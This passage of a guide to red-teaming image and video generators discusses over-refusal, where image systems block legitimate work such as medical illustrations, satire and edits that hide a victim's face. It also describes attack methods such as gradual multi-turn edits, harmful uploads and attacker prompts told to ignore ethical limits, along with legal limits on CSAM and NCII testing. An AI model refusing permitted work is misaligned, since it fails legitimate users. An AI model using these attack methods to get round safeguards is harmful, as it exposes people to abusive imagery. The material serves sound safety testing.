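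People revise their judgements of how severe a harm is. *Non-consensual intimate images*, by the law firm JMW, reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, was considering whether to treat NCII as severely as CSAM and terrorist content. The authorities took these images more seriously after the Grok scandal, though the images were no worse for the people in them than before.

Company staff usually make this judgement and seldom publish it. OpenAI calls its categories around minors higher-risk but doesn't explain how it ranked them or the others. Google drew on ethics research, its own red-teaming and real incidents, but doesn't explain how it weighed these sources. A team can at least show its own reasoning. It could ask two groups to score the list separately, one from the product team and one including people whose faces or work others have misused, then discuss every score that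 differs by two points or more. Whoever settles a disagreement should sign the decision and give a reason, so that a later team can tell whether it was a considered choice or a guess.

### Why over-refusal belongs on the list

A developer could prevent every other harm on the list by refusing every request. Google notes that such a policy for Veo 3 would break none of its safety rules but would fail users. Over-refusal needs its own row because tests for the other harms count a blocked request as a success, so a team that ran only those tests would see every extra filter as progress.

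Restrictions can also block people whose legitimate work resembles forbidden material. An art teacher needs nudes for a life-drawing lesson. A nurse writing a leaflet about breast self-examination needs a picture of a breast. A journalist may want to reconstruct an attack from witness accounts, and a political cartoonist has to draw politicians. OpenAI lists religious satire among the things its image safeguards should prevent, and when it launched Sora 2, it didn't let users generate public figures from a written prompt. Both rules prevent some abuse, but they also stop satirists whose work would be legal in many countries.

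The trade-off differs between harms. Sora 2's self-harm checks caught nearly all the harmful test videos, but wrongly blocked a larger share of harmless ones than the checks in any other category. They could easily block a charity's film about suicide prevention.

Over-refusal usually scores low on severity, since the nurse can find a picture elsewhere. But it can be very common, and a refused user may leave without complaining. In a product for hospitals it might rank near the top, because a medical illustration tool needs to be able to draw bodies.

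### Why testers can't simply try to make CSAM

Testers can check whether a product will produce most kinds of harmful content by asking for it, but with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a successful attempt may be a crime. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), explain that CSAM is illegal in most countries, as is intentionally generating it. Because access is restricted, researchers also have no standard test set or public benchmark for comparing safeguards.

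In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (November 2025), the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that existing law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce NCII or extreme pornography, as well as CSAM, or exposed them to significant legal risk for doing so. He added that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail".

American testers were in a similar position when Mithani (2025) reviewed the law that September in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. No federal rule protected companies or researchers who tested for CSAM. Arkansas and some other states had exempted such testing from their own laws, but a state exemption is no defence against a federal charge. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, had committed in 2024 to child-safety principles that called for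 red-teaming against AI-generated CSAM, even though the most direct way of doing so could expose their staff to prosecution.

A team can also produce illegal material by accident while testing something else, such as how the picture-book app edits a child's holiday photographs. Before testing starts, it therefore needs legal advice and a written plan for stopping, restricting access and reporting. Deleting the file and carrying on is not enough. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that US law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM promptly once they become aware of it.

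### Indirect assessment

Developers can instead test whether a model produces lawful content and infer from the results the risk that it would produce illegal content. Stability AI used prompts about adult nudity and adult sexual activity as indicators of whether a model might produce CSAM. If a model showed a harmful ability, the company would train it further to remove that ability before release. Stability AI reported testing all of its models this way and finding CSAM-related problems in none of them.

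Those percentages are hard to interpret because Stability AI doesn't say how many models it tested, how many prompts it used, or what result would have counted as a problem. A company that tested three models lightly could publish the same two figures as one that tested thirty thoroughly.

The inference is also uncertain. Mithani reports that, in Thorn's view, a model that can depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. Removing one of these abilities should make the model safer, but nobody knows how complete the removal has to be. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results on a harmless combination. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. So a model that rarely draws nudity in a test may still be able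 to combine it with other concepts.

Kale and colleagues add that test prompts may not resemble what offenders do. They also point out that offenders retrain openly released models on their own computers, where the developer's filters no longer apply. Stability AI releases some of its models openly, and an indirect test of the original model can't show what it will produce after someone else retrains it.

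Stability AI has more direct evidence from before it released Stable Diffusion 3, when it red-teamed the model with a UK police unit that works covertly against online child abuse. They could not generate any CSAM. This is stronger evidence than the percentages because specialists who know how offenders behave make better testers than engineers who have to guess. But it covers only one model at one point in time, and Stability AI doesn't say how long they tried.

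More detail would help outsiders judge such claims, but Kale and colleagues warn that it could also lead offenders to the weakest models. A developer could reduce that danger by publishing how many models it tested and what it counted as a failure, while keeping the prompts private.

### Authorised testing in the UK

The UK has legislated to let approved testers check directly. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains how it would work:

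1. Ministers draft regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences involving CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography. Parliament has to approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people to test. The regulations may let the minister attach conditions and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
3. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the cost of authorising and monitoring them.
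4. The regulations may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. The government's factsheet of 11 May describes the defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit testing by relevant organisations. A tester cannot rely on the defence, even with good motives, until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester.

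The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. But a laboratory studying such a tool would have to possess it, which the testing defence is supposed to allow. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offence as not yet in force.

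### US proposals to protect testers

In the United States, Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues recommended in July 2025 that Congress create a safe harbour, a narrow legal protection for companies that test their models for CSAM. Mithani describes alternatives. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as its 2022 policy change spared good-faith security researchers from charges under the main federal hacking law. The president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work on a large scale.

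The main objection is that offenders might pose as safety staff. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people the company employs or has under contract. That would make abuse harder, but it would leave out independent researchers, who are often best placed to contradict a developer. They already have less protection in other areas of testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Under the British approach, a minister chooses whom to authorise, and so could include independent testers but could also leave out critics.

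A safe harbour also faces a political objection. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people on Capitol Hill see it as a favour to big technology companies that they think deserve punishment. This is a weak reason to leave the law as it is, because the companies' legal risk doesn't help the children whom better-tested models would protect.

In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn was still urging Congress to hold hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith. The guidelines concern screening training data for abuse images, so they wouldn't cover a tester who generates new ones.

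### Laws on intimate images and nudification tools

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Recent laws on these tools, and on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) more generally, differ in whether they apply to supplying the tool, making the picture or publishing it.

| Place | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
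| UK | Crime to make or supply a nudification tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK | Platforms must remove reported NCII within 48 hours | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU | Ban on AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM, subject to the conditions described earlier | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| US | Take It Down Act: crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images | Signed 19 May 2025 |
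| US | Take It Down Act: platforms must remove reported NCII within 48 hours | Applies since 19 May 2026 |

Testers need to check when a law takes effect, which can be months after it passes. The UK offence of creating NCII became law in the summer of 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* gives 6 February 2026 as the day it took effect. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the government's sudden haste to the Grok controversy.

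The UK offence that matters most to developers is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It carries up to three years in prison for making, adapting or supplying something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer was doing that. An ordinary photo editor should fall outside the offence unless its maker designs or advertises it for that use. A developer charged with the offence has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A dated record of red-teaming and the resulting fixes would be useful evidence for this defence, but a record of known failures left unfixed could help the prosecution.

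US federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act punishes people who post fake nudes and requires platforms to remove them, but it doesn't ban the tools that make them. Pfefferkorn questions whether its requirement to remove duplicates is constitutional. A House bill would also prohibit producing such images, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists it only as introduced. In June 2026, MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* reported that two senators were adding several online-safety bills to the annual defence bill, including the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies that host abuse material.

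Testing for NCII is easier to do lawfully than testing for CSAM, because adults can consent. The UK offence of creating an intimate image applies only if the depicted person hasn't agreed. A team can recruit adults who give written permission for tests on their own photographs, let them withdraw that permission, and agree in advance who will see the results and when to delete them. It can't use a celebrity's photograph or a stranger's profile picture this way, even if a real attacker would. Children can't give that permission, so a developer that has to show European regulators that its safeguards work may have direct evidence for intimate images of adults and only indirect evidence for CSAM.

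## Choosing the testers, their access and their instructions

Once a team has a ranked list of harms and knows its legal limits, it has to decide who will test for those harms, which version of the product the testers will use and what instructions to give them. Two competent teams can report different weaknesses in the same product because they made these choices differently.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI has used outside testers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They suggest starting with what the developer doesn't yet know about the product, then writing a question for each area of testing that covers the risk, who might be harmed and who or what might cause the harm. The answers help determine whom to recruit. OpenAI gave priority to areas such as natural science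 and cybersecurity when testing the language model GPT-4, while experience with misleading pictures and biased portrayals mattered more for DALL-E 3.

### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Most likely to find | Main costs | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal specialists | Faults in unreleased features and weak points in the safety stack | Salaries | Harms outside the staff's own experience |
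| Outside experts | Harms that only someone from a profession, region or language community would recognise | Fees, and time to arrange access | Problems outside their specialism |
| Contractors | Many variations on known harms | Hourly pay, training and supervision | Harms their instructions don't mention |
| Members of the public | Odd failures in everyday use | Recruitment, support and checking of results | Harms to groups that don't turn up |
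| Automated testers | How often a known failure recurs across thousands of attempts | Computing, and people to check the scoring | Harms that nobody has described to them |

Internal teams can start earliest, and developers can use them when legal or commercial secrecy rules out outsiders. Internal teams can also work on a large scale. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 across text, audio, images and video. Google doesn't say how many involved media generators, how long they took or how many led to a change in a product. It also uses outside evaluators, but it mentions only cyberattacks and manipulation as risks they examined, which doesn't show that they checked its pictures and videos to the same extent.

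Outsiders bring knowledge that the staff lack, and they have less reason to protect the product. In tests of GPT-4o's speech features, OpenAI's outside testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers, though nobody had asked it to. Ahmad and colleagues add that independent testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. They don't remove these conflicts entirely, because the developer still chooses the testers and decides which findings to publish. Some testers also have interests of their own, because early access can give them a head start in research or business.

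Expertise matters for judging outputs as well as provoking them. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can reliably score simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Testing a tool for medical illustrations therefore requires someone, such as a surgeon, who would notice a misplaced artery.

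Language and culture need similar care. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 language models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, although the later stage of training, including safety training, had used only English. The models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But these languages are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for languages with less training data. They also want testers to reconsider what counts as harm in each culture. For pictures, translating the prompt isn't enough, because a tester also has to notice when a gesture that is friendly in one country is obscene in another.

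Microsoft has moved from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. Its free tool PyRIT produces variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the results, including pictures. It can also repeat a request many times to estimate how often a failure occurs, which one person can't do well by hand. A practical order is to let internal staff explore for a few days, give outside experts the areas the staff understand least, and then automate variations on whatever either group finds. Contractors can label the results while the experts check a sample.

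### What each level of access can prove

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. A test at one level supports only some conclusions about the next.

| Version under test | What testers can learn | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Which harmful abilities are emerging | That the finished product will be equally dangerous, or that abilities missing now will stay missing |
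| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses, and what later training has added | That the whole safety stack works |
| Unreleased model with its model and system safeguards | Roughly what users will meet at launch | That the company will detect and ban abusive accounts |
| Released product | How all the protections work together, including account bans | Anything in time to protect the first users |

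Tests on the early model can overstate or understate the final model's risks. A fault may disappear once OpenAI adds safeguards, which would make the finding useless for a release decision. A model that hasn't had its later training is also harder to use and may not show all its eventual abilities. If testers fail to get a convincing fake photograph from an early version, the team should repeat the test on the final one.

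The interface also affects what testers can do. Through a programming interface, a tester can send thousands of requests automatically. The ordinary app is slower but closer to what users experience, and a special testing screen can show several outputs side by side. With a product like Sora 2, much of the risk may come from the app itself.

Outsiders without deep access can still do useful work. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often work as well as mathematical attacks that need full access to a model, and sometimes better. But getting permission can be harder than finding a fault. Michael Feffer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, and his co-authors asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models for a study of red-teaming instructions. None replied, and the team did not test those models. Stanford HAI also found that no leading developer fully protects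 outside researchers. A shortage of published outside tests is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe.

### What happened when the public tested image generators

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition whose first round ran from July to October 2023. It used DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Those models are now so old that we can learn little about current products from their failures, but we can still learn from how people searched for those failures and disagreed about them.

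Participants looked for prompts that seemed innocent but produced unsafe pictures. They typed a prompt into a website and saw up to 12 results in random order, without knowing which model had made each one. To submit a harmful picture, they answered four questions: how they had got it, what it really showed, what kind of harm it contained and which group it targeted. Five professional raters, from a pool of 14, then judged each submission. Participants earned points for each rater who considered the prompt safe but the picture unsafe, and varied submissions multiplied their score.

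In this round, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. One participant tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied more than a third of the submissions, so the organisers analysed only a sample of that person's work. Participants said they hadn't used any particular attack for about half of all submissions, which makes the exercise more relevant to benign users than a contest in breaking filters would be.

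The participants and the professional raters agreed fairly well about nudity but hardly at all about stereotypes.

| Harm | Pictures participants gave this label | Pictures at least one rater gave it | Pictures at least three of five raters gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

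Participants had little reason to exaggerate to climb the leaderboard, because a picture that the raters considered safe earned no points. Quaye and colleagues suspect that participants and raters disagreed because of their different backgrounds and experiences, and they concede that the raters were probably much less diverse. A team that relied on a majority vote would have kept only three of the 407 reports of stereotyping. It would do better to keep the minority judgements and ask the people who made them what they saw.

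Automated checks also missed problems that the raters found. This happened with about a third of the submitted prompts. The software also passed about a tenth of the pictures even though the raters had judged them unsafe. Participants had picked out the troublesome cases, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. They do suggest that a team shouldn't use the filter it is testing to choose which outputs people look at.

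The competition was open to everyone, but the organisers recruited mainly through universities. Visits to the website suggest that more than half the participants were in North America and a fifth in Asia, with almost none in Africa or Oceania.

### Whose interests count

Opening testing to the public therefore doesn't determine whose views are heard. Singh and colleagues ask whether organisers treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. They also complain that the public gets to judge only finished systems, and this applies to Adversarial Nibbler. Its participants could win a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish their work, but these rewards gave them no say over the models.

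Singh and colleagues also see public events as a way for people to learn how these systems fail and how to live with them. That is useful, but a developer shouldn't count it as evidence that its product is safer. One security practitioner they interviewed complained that much AI red-teaming consists of ordinary checks that should have happened before release. If so, volunteers at these events may be doing a company's routine testing for it.

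Some organisers have chosen participants for their knowledge of a particular setting. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined researchers and journalists to judge five language models' answers to questions about voting. In the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and Black Tech Street combined red-teaming with trying out uses of AI in key areas of Black life. A similar event for an image editor could bring together teachers, teenagers and people who have had fake nudes made of them.

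Singh and colleagues also want developers to use everyday experiences of harm to work out what safety people can reasonably expect, and to deal with those harms early in development. The public can help with only part of this, because a company may be unable to show an unreleased product to hundreds of people and can't invite them to search for CSAM. It could pay a small panel from affected groups to work with it from the earliest designs, then hold a larger event once there is a product to try.

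### How instructions change the findings

Both volunteers and professionals will mostly look where their instructions point them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them using human testers and 190 automated. They found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions or their setting varied:

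- **The task:** how narrow the subject is, what system testers attack and through which interface, and whether they write prompts, judge outputs or do both.
- **The text:** its length, its examples and its definitions of harm.
- **The people:** the expertise they need, their incentives and whether they work at the same time.
- **The rules:** what testers may do, how much time or how many attempts they get, how they report results and how someone judges success.

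Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and the time allowed for human testers ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Instructions for people often set limits on their conduct, while those for automated attackers commonly tell the model to ignore ethical limits, because it might otherwise refuse the task.

To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers ran a simulation:

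1. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.
2. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm: to people's autonomy, to their bodies and to their minds. For each kind, it named the risk at three levels of detail, from a broad area to one specific harm. This gave 45 instruction sets.
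3. The same model used each set to write 100 attack prompts, which an automated method then refined.
4. The researchers sent every prompt to five language models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results.
5. Another model scored each response out of ten. A score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
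| Risk named broadly | 18.3% |
| Risk named at a middle level | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

The least effective level of detail depended on the type of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell steadily for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%, and for harm to autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%. It recovered only for psychological harm, rising from 16.0% at the middle level to 22.7% when the instructions named one harm. Feffer and colleagues think a specific request may trigger a model's strongest safeguards or leave the attacker too few options to explore.

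Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Their explanation is that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use its existing knowledge, while long ones give it more detail. Medium-length ones may restrict it without helping enough.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original texts. Only two of the five texts contained examples and only two contained definitions, so the comparison is between a few documents that differ in many other ways. The effect of definitions was also barely statistically significant.

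On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the model under test, which holds if choosing the harm counts as part of the instructions. The remaining differences between the five texts shifted the odds by a factor of only about 1.16, after the analysis accounted for examples and definitions. All the factors together explained about a tenth of the variation, but the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

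None of the targets made pictures, video or speech, and no human testers used the instructions, so a team can't use the percentages to decide how long its brief for an image generator should be. Definitions might even have the opposite effect on people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may trigger a model's safety refusals, which wouldn't happen to a human tester, and a clear definition of stereotyping might have helped the participants and raters in Adversarial Nibbler understand each other. The success rate also doesn't measure variety, so a hundred nearly identical nudes would raise it without revealing anything new.

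The broader lesson carries over better, because it depends less on how language models behave. If the instructions mention only nudity, few fraud findings are no evidence that the product resists fraud. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish their instructions, or to describe them along the thirteen dimensions if the full text would help attackers. A low success rate does mean little without the instructions, but they go a little far in calling success rates uninterpretable without them, since a high rate of fake nudes would be alarming whatever the testers had read.

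A team can also run a small version of the experiment itself by giving half its testers a broad instruction and the other half a detailed one, then comparing the kinds of failure each group finds. This would fit OpenAI's practice of using open-ended instructions to look for new risks and more structured ones for known threats.

### Pay, secrecy and disturbing output

The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed paid testers between $38 and $2,000. People in Korea with personal experience of stereotyping received $38 for a session of under an hour, and security professionals received $2,000 for a much longer engagement, so the hourly rates may differ less than the totals. Paying by the hour is usually safer than paying for each success, because a tester paid per success could earn more by repeating one easy failure than by looking for others. A team that wants to offer prizes can reward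 variety, as Adversarial Nibbler did.

Testers may have to look at cruel material all day and think like the people who want it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. The people best able to recognise an insult are often the ones it hurts. Testers should be able to refuse to work on a category of harm without losing pay, even after they have started.

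Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers stop when they need to. Adversarial Nibbler's organisers thought it would be unethical to make participants review other people's submissions, so they gave that work to professional raters with specialised support. Automation reduces people's exposure to disturbing material but doesn't end it. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked their automated attackers' output. For pictures and video, a team can blur previews, switch off sound by default and keep shifts short. Support should continue after a contract ends, since some reactions come later.

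Developers have two good reasons to ask testers for secrecy. Testers may see an unreleased product, and they may find a way around a safeguard that could help attackers if it became public before the company fixed it. Both reasons are temporary, so the agreement should have an end date. Neither reason justifies forbidding testers to say that they took part, report a crime or disagree with the company's published account. An outside expert who can't contradict the developer still adds knowledge, but readers should give little weight to that expert's independence.

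Ahmad and colleagues suggest several things a developer might disclose, including the versions tested, the dates, the categories of harm and the testers' backgrounds. The developer can publish all of these without revealing how anyone got past a safeguard. The testers should have a chance to correct this description before it is published.

### What to put in the written brief

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, divides red-teaming into eight phases. Several phase names come from computer security and may be unclear for a media generator, so the right-hand column below applies the phases to the invented picture-book app.

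| Phase | What the brief should contain |
|---|---|
| Planning | The app's purpose and users, the harms in order of priority, the legal limits, dates, pay and who can stop the test |
| Reconnaissance | What the app can do, its known weaknesses and as much about its safeguards as the testers need |
| Attack surface mapping | Every route in and out: story text, uploaded photographs, requests for changes, shared links and printed books |
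| Exploitation | Which hostile and ordinary users to imitate, which photographs to use and how often to repeat each request |
| Persistence | Whether a failure returns in a new session, and whether a child's face reappears after a parent deletes the photograph |
| Impact assessment | A severity scale, with space to record who would see the picture and who would suffer |
| Reporting | The product version, exact request, output, type of harm, severity and the tester's reasons, all in restricted storage |
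| Remediation | Who will fix each fault, by when, and who will repeat the test |

The brief also has to give each tester a manageable task. It might say, "Act as a parent whose child is about to go into hospital. Spend an hour making books from the photographs supplied, and make each book ten times. Record anything that might frighten a four-year-old, even if it breaks no rule. Then spend an hour on whatever worries you most." The team can compare testers' results from the first hour, and testers can use the second to look for problems the team hadn't thought of.

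Testers will sometimes disagree with the company about what is harmful, so the brief should ask them to report anything they consider harmful, even if it breaks no existing rule. A picture like that may show that the company needs a new rule. If testers come across anything that might be illegal, the brief should instead tell them to stop, not to copy or send the file, and to call the person whose name and number are at the top of the first page.

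## Testing image generators

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tests in which people typed requests and examined the resulting pictures. DALL·E 3 accepted only text, and ChatGPT expanded each request into a more detailed one before passing it to the image model. Outside experts tested the system at several stages, both in ChatGPT and through the developer interface, which had different safeguards. They covered risks including weapons, misinformation, sexual images and bias.

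Some of the failures came from ordinary requests. When asked for a person enjoying a picnic, for example, an early version could produce a suggestive picture. This happened most noticeably with women. OpenAI changed the system so that when a classifier detected such a picture, the model redrew it while steering away from sexual content. On prompts chosen because they tended to cause the problem, the rate fell to 0.7%, but OpenAI doesn't give the earlier rate.

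Image generators can also depict real people when the user hasn't named anyone. This happened in some cases during a trial of more than 100,000 requests, which produced about 3,500 pictures of public figures. OpenAI added safeguards and tested them with two sets of 500 requests. A language model wrote the first set, which asked for public figures. None of the resulting pictures showed one, compared with 2.5% for the early version. The second set came from the trial and contained requests likely to cause the problem, and about 0.7% of them still did. Testing with only the first set would have missed these remaining failures.

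Testers also need to look beyond an image's main subject. OpenAI's classifier for sexual images originally caught only one of 64 difficult examples, many of which had a small offensive area in an otherwise harmless picture. After OpenAI cleaned the training data, added pictures with offensive patches pasted in, and made the classifier examine several parts of each image, the classifier caught 50.

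### What changed by Images 2.5

Each new ability has added something to test.

| Product | New abilities | What testers need to add |
|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | Photograph uploads, photographic realism, instructional diagrams | Harmful edits, pictures of children, dangerous instructions |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Greater realism, dense text, web search, several pictures per request | Forged documents, false news, harm spread across a set of pictures |
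| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Closer likenesses, more precise edits over many turns, sketches, shared prompts | Gradual edits, and shared prompts applied to other people's photographs |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The December 2025 version, announced in OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), had already made photo edits more precise. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the changes in the last row. A reporter who tried that version for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found it much better at preserving the likeness of people and pets, and thought its pictures were getting harder to recognise as AI.

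Web search makes even a plain text request harder to test, because in thinking mode Images 2.0 can look something up before it draws. A tester might ask for a picture of that morning's train crash, then check whether the tool has invented casualties or put the wrong company's name on the train. The tester should save the search results with the picture, because the same request may use different pages the next day. OpenAI's Images 2.0 card lists web search as a new ability but reports no separate test of it.

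### Uploaded photographs

When an image generator accepts uploaded photographs, testers can vary both the picture and the instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that took images and text and answered in text, and found the image input much easier to attack than the text input. A team that varies only the wording of requests could therefore miss the more vulnerable input.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the picture and the instruction. They paired each of 330 harmless and 330 harmful pictures, across 11 categories, with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as to improve the quality. Three would reduce harm, for example by hiding sensitive content, and three would make the picture more harmful or help to spread it. The table shows how often two commercial systems refused.

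| Instruction | Gemini, harmless picture | Gemini, harmful picture | GPT, harmless picture | GPT, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Reduces harm | 11.2% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Increases harm | 86.9% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Both systems responded far more to the words than to the picture. When the instruction was harmful, the content of the photograph made almost no difference. The sexual category was a partial exception, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of requests with harmless pictures but only 24.4% of those with harmful ones.

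Yang and colleagues count refusing a neutral edit of a harmful picture as a success, though they admit this is debatable. Refusing makes sense for some sexual images, but a newspaper's picture editor may need to brighten a photograph of a bombing. The middle row is more worrying, because the systems refused about a fifth of the attempts to make harmful pictures less harmful. Such refusals could stop someone from hiding a victim's face before reporting an attack.

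The researchers recorded whether a system returned a picture, but not whether the picture was harmful. They also tested smaller and older models, gpt-image-1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so their percentages don't describe Images 2.5, for which OpenAI has added a check that considers the upload and instruction together. Their design would still be a good test of that check. If the check works, refusals should change when the tester swaps the photograph but keeps the same instruction.

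They also found that Alibaba's paid Qwen image editor blocked about 7% of requests, while the downloadable model it is based on blocked none. A company that builds a product on the downloadable model can't assume the product has even the paid service's modest protection.

### Edits of real people

A tester who edits a real person's photograph has to judge whether the edit is acceptable and whether the result still looks like that person. The tester could take a consenting adult's picture and change the background, then the person's clothes, expression and companions. Someone who knows the person should check each result, because a good likeness could persuade an employer that the person was drunk at work, while a poor one may not embarrass anyone.

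When OpenAI introduced photo uploads in March 2025, it prohibited edits of realistic pictures of children. It built a classifier to recognise such pictures and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier caught 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but a fifth of the images it flagged were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults couldn't edit their own pictures. Testers should include pictures of such adults, and family photos with a child at the edge of the frame.

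A change of policy can change which test results count as failures. OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figure, so a recognisable politician counted as a failure. In 2025 it began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they had opted out or the picture broke another rule, such as those on sexual or violent content. Testers now have to judge what the politician is doing in the picture, because a test that still expects every public figure to be blocked would wrongly count acceptable satire as a failure.

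Some abuse won't be visible to any grader. OpenAI acknowledges that users may bully someone with an image whose meaning only the victim would understand. For example, classmates could taunt a boy with a picture of him beside the swimming pool where he nearly drowned, and a grader who didn't know about the accident would see nothing wrong. Testing more hostile prompts won't reveal this kind of abuse, so the product also needs a way for the boy to report the picture.

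Precise editing over several turns creates another problem, because each change can look minor. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned them into four kinds of request, each part of which was meant to seem safe on its own. Three language models judged the results, and their combined scores agreed closely with human raters' scores. The table shows how often two commercial models produced harmful content.

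| How the tester asked | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| One picture and an instruction | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Two pictures and an instruction | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| A series of edits | 31.3% | 53.9% |

GPT-5 did worst when combining pictures, and Gemini did worst over a series of edits. Gemini was no more likely to fail with two pictures than with text alone, so teams should test every route rather than assume the most complicated one is the most dangerous. A low rate of harmful results also does not necessarily mean a model is safe. OmniGen2, an openly released model, produced harmful results for 55.8% of text requests but only 26.1% of requests with two pictures, possibly because it was bad at combining pictures. Lee and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a separate measure to distinguish safe behaviour from a failure to follow instructions.

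For a product that supports long conversations, the tester should save the picture after every turn and compare the last one with the original. If the product eventually refuses, the tester should also check whether the previous picture was already harmful and whether the user can still download it.

### Text and several pictures in one output

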